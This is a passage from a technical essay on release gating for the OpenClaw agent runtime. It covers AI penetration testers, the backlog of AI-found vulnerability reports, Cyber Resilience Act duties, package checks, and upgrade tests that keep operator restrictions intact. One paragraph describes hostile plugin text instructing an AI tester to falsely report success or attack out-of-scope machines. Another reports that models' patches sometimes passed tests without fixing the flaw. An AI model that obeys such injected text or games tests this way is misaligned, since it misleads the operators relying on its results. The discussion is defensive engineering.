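| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 15 |

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, but only two of them in Codex and none in CyAgent. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Claude Code, which isn't in the table, refused the task. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

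The experiment used 2025 models. The agents available in late 2026 are much stronger, as Dinaburg's repeated escapes from an updated virtual machine suggest, so the ranking probably understates what AI testers can now do. However, the researchers' own system did best, and a university network is quite different from an agent runtime. For example, ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces, which would matter when testing an approval window. The experiment also did not measure repeated tests of one product, where an agent might keep finding the same few flaws.

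A project can measure this itself by running the AI tester several times on an old release with known flaws, much as it would evaluate an AI code reviewer.

An AI tester is also an agent with shell access, and it reads a lot of hostile text. A malicious plugin could contain instructions to report success or to attack a machine outside the scope. Ruiz recommends sandboxes for tests in a staging environment, human approval before an agent proves that a flaw is exploitable, and an emergency stop for systems close to production. The test machine should enforce the network limits, because hostile text could override an instruction to stay in scope.

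Based on current evidence, it makes sense to run AI-driven penetration tests on every release candidate and use human testers for the periodic full test. A confirmed finding from an AI test can block a release, but an AI test that finds nothing shouldn't replace the human test.

### When findings outnumber fixes

When testing is cheap, checking and repairing the flaws becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic has used its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software since November 2025 and publishes a ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an Infosecurity Magazine article, reports an analysis of that ledger by the security company VulnCheck. On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers.

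Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows a higher figure for the same date, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this figure includes every fix a maintainer has released, while the 217 depends on the status in the ledger. Many of the reports were also recent. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries had appeared since 8 September. The number of flaws marked as fixed in the ledger rose by only 15 in that time.

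Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity.

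For a release gate, the simplest rule would be to block while any report is open. A project with a backlog could then never publish, even to deliver the fixes it has finished. A gate that ignores the backlog would let known serious flaws through. It is more useful to compare the candidate with the version that people already run:

- A confirmed serious flaw that is new in the candidate should block it, because publication would make users less safe.
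- If both versions have the flaw, holding back the candidate doesn't protect anyone and may delay other fixes. The release can go ahead with a named owner and a deadline for the repair. It should wait if it would expose more people to the flaw, for instance by switching on the affected feature by default.
- An unconfirmed report should not block by itself, but somebody should try to reproduce any that describes serious harm before the release.

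Deadlines can slip, so the project also needs a limit on how many serious flaws it may postpone. It could track postponed flaws the way OpenClaw tracks failed tests. OpenClaw stores its waiver policy with the release tools and keeps each failure visible next to the reason for waiving it.

The backlog will still grow if reports arrive faster than people can handle them. If maintainers have 30 hours a week and each report takes two hours, they can handle 15. An AI tester that sends 40 a week would add 250 reports to the backlog in ten weeks. Running it less often would shorten the backlog without making the software safer, since attackers can run similar tools. The computing time would be better used to reproduce findings and merge duplicates before a person sees them.

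Letting models write the fixes is riskier. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six difficult vulnerabilities under various conditions. Both models had low success rates. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. A retest should therefore include variations on the attack that the author of the fix, human or AI, has not seen.

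### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for products with digital elements. Annex I, as reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. They must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, in relation to the risk, and provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible.

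The testing rule does not mention penetration tests or specify how often to test. A manufacturer could probably meet it without a penetration test before every release, but would struggle to justify testing a product only once. The rule on separate updates favours a small set of release checks for urgent fixes.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The rules on testing, repairs and updates apply from 11 December 2027, which Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act* also gives as the Act's general start date. The Act puts lighter duties on organisations that support open-source software without selling it. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would normally have the full duties of a manufacturer, whatever testing the open-source project does.

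### OpenClaw's release checks

OpenClaw's published release checks do not include a penetration test. Neither its June stage table nor the October description of its Full Release Validation has a stage in which a person or an AI agent tries to break the release candidate, and penetration testing is not among the five topics in its current index of release tests.

The maintainers may still commission tests privately. The early security policy named Jamieson O'Reilly, who has a background in penetration testing, as the person responsible for security. OpenClaw also uses OpenAI's Codex Security to search for flaws. But users cannot tell from the published gate whether anyone attacked a particular version before its release.

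## Clean install and upgrade tests

OpenClaw's published gate blocks a release if the candidate can't be installed or can't replace an older version, though it has no penetration test. A clean install test puts the release candidate on a machine with no earlier version or saved state. An upgrade test installs a published older version, adds realistic state, updates it to the candidate and checks the result.

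Clean install and upgrade tests can find security flaws that other tests miss. A clean install reveals the defaults that a new user gets. Developers rarely see these because their machines hold months of old settings. A developer who has already turned the sandbox on won't notice that new installations start without it. For example, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register, mentions a new sandbox for untrusted code that is off by default. After the first start, a test can record whether the sandbox is on, who can message the agent and which connections the Gateway accepts, then compare these with the documentation. This comparison won't catch a weak default that the developers chose and documented.

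An upgrade can loosen settings without anyone noticing. Suppose Alice allows only two plugins, and a new version renames the setting that holds her list. If the updater ignores the old name, the list disappears. A runtime that treats a missing list as "no restrictions" would then load every installed plugin. Anthropic's sandbox runtime once treated an empty list of domains this way. The agent would still answer Alice's messages, so nothing would look broken. An update can also leave old plugin code on the disk, or install a security fix while the old Gateway process keeps running the flawed code.

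Tests of the source tree can miss undeclared dependencies as well as files left out of the package. If the package doesn't declare a library it needs, the program works for the developer, whose folder already contains the library, but fails for the user. For older candidates that carry their own list of locked dependencies, OpenClaw compares that list with the package's declared dependencies. The candidate fails if the two don't match, even if npm reports a successful installation, because a library already on the test machine can hide the omission.

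### One package from build to publication

OpenClaw builds and packs the runtime once for each candidate, and every later step uses the same file.

1. A build server packs one exact commit into a tarball, the compressed file that npm users download.
2. The server records the tarball's SHA-256 digest, a type of hash.
3. Scripts check the contents. They reject forbidden files and, according to OpenClaw's June policy, any package without the files for the browser dashboard, which an earlier release had left out. They also limit the unpacked size.
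4. A test installs the tarball in a bare container, which has Node and Git but no copy of OpenClaw's source code.
5. The test asks the installed program for its version and help text. A fuller test, described by OpenClaw, goes through the setup wizard in a simulated terminal, checks the resulting settings and files, starts the Gateway and requests a health report.
6. The upgrade and plugin tests use the same tarball. So do nine combinations of installation and upgrade on Linux, Windows and macOS, which OpenClaw requires for a full validation.
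7. OpenClaw publishes that tarball without rebuilding it, then installs the published version in an empty folder to check that the registry delivers a working package.

A test result applies only to the exact file tested. Two builds of the same commit can differ, for instance because OpenClaw's Docker builds fetch current Debian and npm updates. If one package passes the upgrade tests but users get a later rebuild, they receive an untested package. OpenClaw therefore requires a fresh candidate whenever the tarball differs, even at the same commit.

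The release record also needs the commit, because a maintainer can't identify the code to repair from a digest alone. OpenClaw's *Evidence to keep* calls for both the commit that passed validation and the release commit. These two commits may differ only in the changelog. It also rules out waivers for failures in package integrity, installation and upgrades.

Checking an extension's digest is more reliable than checking its version number. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) describes an extension that had the name and version number of Anthropic's coding tool. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), only one of its files differed from the normal extension. That file gave the attacker remote access, and a test that checked only the extension's version would have passed.

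Some of OpenClaw's upgrade tests guard against such mix-ups by comparing the installed files with the saved tarball after the update, before checking anything else. According to OpenClaw, this distinguishes builds that share a version number.

A digest doesn't make a package trustworthy, though. If an attacker tampers with the build, as one could have done through Cline's cache, the server will record the malicious package's digest and every later test will use that package. A second, separate build could reveal the tampering, but only if the project can produce identical packages from identical source code.

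### The exposure of Claude Code's source

On 31 March 2026, users found that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code's npm package exposed the program's source code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the package contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code users run to the original source. Anyone could use it to read nearly 2,000 files with more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the version, but copies had already spread.

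Anthropic confirmed the exposure to Fortune, calling it a "release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Anthropic said the package exposed no customer data or credentials. The package did reveal how the runtime instructs and restricts the model, which could help someone get around those restrictions.

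The press accounts disagree about where the source code was. Nolan writes that Anthropic appears to have uploaded it to npm. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes a debugging file that pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The difference matters for the choice of test:

- If the code was in the package, a search for original source files might have found it. A size limit might also have worked, since 512,000 lines of 40 characters come to about 20 MB.
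- If the package only pointed to an archive, both checks could have passed. A ban on source maps would still have stopped the release, but the archive would have stayed public until somebody corrected the storage permissions.

Banning source maps is therefore the safer rule, and it takes very little computing time. A script unpacks the finished tarball and fails if any filename ends in `.map`. It has to check the tarball rather than the source folder because the build creates the source maps.

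Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards. If so, the safeguards ran and let the file through. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, blamed a "manual deploy step that should have been better automated", according to ITPro. Automation would prevent a forgotten step, but an automated release can still publish the wrong file unless it checks the contents. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, so Anthropic had good reason to add a regression test a year before the second exposure.

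OpenClaw's content checks have limits too. Its release check writes an inventory of the built files before it examines the package, so the inventory can reveal a missing file but may also include an unwanted file that the build created. The list of forbidden files covers only problems that somebody has anticipated. Comparing each package with the previous release and having a person approve any new kind of file would help.

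OpenClaw also published version 2026.4.26 with unwanted local build metadata files. In September, its checks still allowed these files in that version, with a warning, but not in newer packages. By November, OpenClaw had removed this exception, so a package that old can now pass only with test tools from the same period.

### An upgrade that must keep its restrictions

OpenClaw's upgrade test legacy-operator-state checks whether an operator's restrictions survive. OpenClaw describes the procedure in unusual detail:

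1. The test installs a published version, such as 2026.8.33.
2. Using that version's own commands, it schedules a job that has no named agent. It then creates a second agent, called `ops`, and a job that belongs to it.
3. It approves certain shell commands, sets a restrictive plugin allowlist and switches off autonomous learning in Skill Workshop, an OpenClaw feature. It also installs a plugin and adds a skill to the workspace.
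4. The agent answers a message through a fake model server, which shows that the old version works without making the test depend on a live model.
5. The test records the agents, approvals, conversations and database formats.
6. The old version's updater installs the candidate. In the stricter mode of the test, it must also replace the running Gateway process.
7. The test checks the restrictions, sends another message and runs the update a second time.

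| State before the update | What the test requires afterwards | What a fault could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Approved shell commands | The same approvals in the new store, with the old file retired | Commands that the operator never approved |
| Plugin allowlist | The list is intact | Unlisted plugins run inside the Gateway |
| Autonomous learning is off | One setting, with the value "off" | The agent changes its skills without being asked |
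| Two scheduled jobs | Each job belongs to the right agent | A job runs with another agent's powers |
| Gateway login | The new process still uses it | Strangers connect to the Gateway |

For example, an update can mishandle the learning setting. Some older versions turn learning off with `enabled: false`, others with `mode: "off"`, and the candidate may keep the setting in the core settings or in a plugin's settings. The test fails if the setting is missing, switched on or present twice. Two copies are dangerous because the runtime might read one while the operator edits the other.

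The order of the checks matters just as much. OpenClaw's repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, can finish an incomplete migration. If the test ran this command before checking the approvals, it would repair the damage and pass, but a user who had only run the update would still have the fault. The test therefore checks the approvals after the update, which may include its own repairs, but before any separate repair.

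A test oracle can also be too strict. OpenClaw stores a version number for its database format, and this number can stay out of date for up to five minutes after a successful migration so that an older updater can finish its work. A test that required the new number immediately would fail a successful upgrade, so the upgrade test checks the migrated contents instead.

Preserving a restriction in the settings file is only half of the job, because the new version could keep the plugin allowlist and stop obeying it. OpenClaw's description mostly covers stored settings and doesn't mention an attempt to load a forbidden plugin after the update. Such an attempt would be easy to add:

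```
function limits_hold(machine):
    return machine.loads_plugin("notes")                  # allowed
       and not machine.loads_plugin("stranger")           # not on the list
       and machine.runs("git status")                     # approved
       and not machine.runs("touch /srv/canary/marker")   # not approved

function test_upgrade(old_version, candidate):
    machine = new_disposable_machine()
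    machine.install(old_version)
    machine.allow_plugins(["notes"])
    machine.approve_only("git status")
    if not limits_hold(machine): return "invalid"

    machine.update_with_old_updater(candidate)
    if machine.installed_files() != candidate.files: return "wrong package"
    if not limits_hold(machine): return "changed"
    return "held"
```

The first call to `limits_hold` is a control, which confirms that the old version enforced the limits. The result "changed" also covers an update that blocks the permitted plugin or command. That fault is safer than failing to enforce the limits, but it may lead Alice to remove the restriction altogether.

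Another OpenClaw scenario already tests behaviour in this way. It installs a custom plugin that imports a file from a neighbouring folder, then updates the runtime. After the update, the plugin has to load and produce the expected value, because a Gateway can report that it is ready while the plugin is broken.

### Plugin updates, downgrades and removal

Plugins have their own versions, so OpenClaw tests them separately from the runtime. One test installs, disables, enables, upgrades, downgrades and removes a plugin. These tests use ordinary plugins, since hostile packages need their own fixtures.

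A downgrade is useful when a new version breaks something, but it can bring back a flaw that the new version fixed. The test should check which code runs after the downgrade. The runtime should warn the operator if the older version has a known vulnerability. The test should also check that if Alice approves a new ability for version 2 and then returns to version 1, a later version 3 doesn't receive abilities she never saw.

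Removal can delete too little, leaving old libraries on the disk where other code may still import them, or too much, which can break another installation on the same machine. OpenClaw gives each npm plugin its own project folder and lets npm remove the dependencies, including those npm has moved to a shared level of that folder. OpenClaw's migration test checks for both failures by planting old plugin debris, which the update must remove, and marker files in shared folders, which it must leave in place.

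An update can also arrive damaged. OpenClaw has a test for nodes, which are processes paired with the Gateway that can run commands on other machines. The test gives a node a malformed update and checks that the working version stays in place. It also checks that a valid update waits until the node has finished its work, including when a command has returned but a program it started is still running. This test runs only on Linux, and developers have to start it deliberately.

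Keeping the working version after a damaged update is normally right, but if the update was meant to close a security hole, keeping the old version leaves it open. The updater should report the failure clearly and try again when a corrected package appears. A test can check that the updater reports the failure and that the process is still running.

Finally, repeating an update should change nothing. If U is the update and s is the saved state, the test requires

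U(U(s)) = U(s).

A faulty migration might add a default entry to an allowlist each time it runs, or reset a choice the operator has made since the first run. These problems would show up only on the second update. OpenClaw checks that repeating an update of an unchanged plugin keeps its installation record, source, dependencies and enabled or disabled state. Changing one setting between the two updates would make the test stronger, because it would also check that the operator's changes survive.

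### Which old versions to start from

Rudolph (2026) writes in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0, or about one every two days. A user who updates every two months could skip more than 25 of them. Each version can save its data slightly differently. The old version's updater also performs the upgrade, so the new release can't fix that updater beforehand and has to work with whichever one the user already has.

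If a project tests v starting versions with s kinds of saved state, it needs v × s runs. OpenClaw lists 15 main scenarios, so four starting versions would give 60 runs if every scenario worked with every version. In September, OpenClaw planned for 12 minutes per run and 30 minutes of shared preparation. On that estimate, the full set would take

30 + 12 × 60 = 750 minutes,

or 12.5 hours of computing time.

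The weekly run is much smaller. It tests legacy-operator-state from each supported starting version and plugin cleanup from only one. Three starting versions therefore need four runs and 78 minutes, and four need five runs and 90 minutes. The starting versions are:

- the latest stable release
- the stable release before it
- the current extended-stable release, if there is one (this channel gets maintenance fixes for an older version)
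- the oldest version that OpenClaw still supports as a starting point.

OpenClaw moves the last of these forward over time. It was 2026.6.34 in September and 2026.8.33 by November.

A separate run, which a maintainer has to start, covers every stable release since 2026.6.1. If there were 30 such releases, one scenario would take about six and a half hours of computing time. Leaving this run out of the ordinary gate is reasonable because most neighbouring releases probably save their data in the same way. However, the gate could miss an upgrade problem if a version outside the selected four used its own format.

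A project would do better to choose some starting versions by what changed in them. OpenClaw 2.0 moved conversations into SQLite, a file-based database, and *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) advises users to back up before upgrading. All the current default starting versions have later version numbers than that change, so upgrades from a July version are covered only by the exhaustive run and by scenarios that imitate the older files. A project could keep the last version before each major format change in its regular set for as long as it supports direct upgrades from that version. For very old installations, OpenClaw recommends upgrading to version 2026.9.5 first, which replaces one untested upgrade with two shorter ones.

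### Time limits

A test that hangs has to stop eventually, so each job needs a time limit. The longest of the package jobs, which tests OpenClaw's ability to upgrade itself, may run for 210 minutes. OpenClaw's *Install smoke and Docker E2E* shows how the developers arrived at this figure. In one measured run, a test that performs several updates spent about 1,558 seconds before its last update. They projected about 2,125 seconds for the whole test, multiplied by roughly 1.5 to allow for slow machines, and added 300 seconds for other work. The result was a limit of 3,500 seconds per test. The machine runs at most two of these tests at once, so the job needs three rounds:

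3 × 3,500 seconds + 20 minutes + 10 minutes = 205 minutes.

The 20 minutes are for another upgrade test and the 10 for preparation. At the projected speed, the three rounds would take about 106 minutes, so most runs should finish well before the limit. But a single update took 9 to 12 minutes on these machines. OpenClaw would need much faster upgrade tests, or fewer of them, to meet its goal of validating an urgent release in about 20 minutes.

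A time limit that is too short causes false failures. A test that restarts the Gateway with its login intact passed in 1,678 to 2,290 seconds in early October, but other runs hit the old limit of 2,280 seconds. The developers raised the limit to 3,420 seconds. A longer limit can hide a real fault, and OpenClaw acknowledges that the new one doesn't fix a recovery command that stays unfinished after the Gateway is healthy again. A user's machine may have no time limit, and the operator may interrupt the update halfway.

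For its largest saved state, OpenClaw calculates the limit from the amount of data. The test contains 4,800 conversations, 23,890 conversation events and 2,200 scheduled jobs. When it repeats the repair command to check that nothing changes, the limit in seconds is

60 + 0.08 × conversations + 0.002 × events + 0.02 × jobs + 20 × plugin folders.

With three plugin folders, the time limit is about 596 seconds. A measured run took 473 seconds, so a run on a moderately slow machine passes, but a change that doubles the time fails.

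### Is the old state realistic?

The main objection to upgrade tests is that they start from a state the developers made up, such as a fresh installation of last month's version, which has none of the history of a real one. A real user may have edited the settings by hand, interrupted an earlier update, filled the disk or installed a plugin that no longer exists. Their server may also have gone through twenty updates since January, each of which left something behind.

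OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges that one set of old permissions is synthetic and that some old conversations in another test were imported in a supported format, not produced by an old runtime. It also notes that an update inside a Docker container doesn't test replacing the whole container image, the way many Docker users upgrade.

The legacy-operator-state test partly addresses the objection by creating its state with the old version's commands, so the files have the format that version writes, including details the developers may have forgotten. Another test, on Linux, uses a real system service and leaves the updater to restart it, so the test can detect an updater that fails to do so. OpenClaw also has valuable regression tests based on reported faults, but each was added only after a user had the problem.

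Copies of real installations would be more realistic, but they contain private messages and credentials, so few users should send them to a public project. Removing the private parts may also remove a strange filename or damaged record that would have made the upgrade fail.

A generator could cover more of the gap without using private data. It would combine old settings, missing files and interrupted updates at random, in the same way as the path generators for sandbox tests. The tester doesn't have to predict the exact result of each upgrade, only that it grants no new powers:

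actions permitted after the update ⊆ actions permitted before it.

If the developers deliberately permit something new, they can list it as an exception. The rule would catch a lost allowlist whatever the cause, provided the test can determine what each version permits. For plugins and approved commands, the test can try a sample of each.

Some combinations will exist only on users' machines, so the updater could apply the same rule there. Before the update, it would list which plugins can load, which commands can run without approval and who can message the agent. Afterwards it would make the list again and ask the operator to confirm anything that has become more permissive. This needs no live model and sends nothing to the developers. The old version would have to report its own permissions correctly, so OpenClaw would need to ship the recording step at least one release before the updater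 could rely on the comparison.
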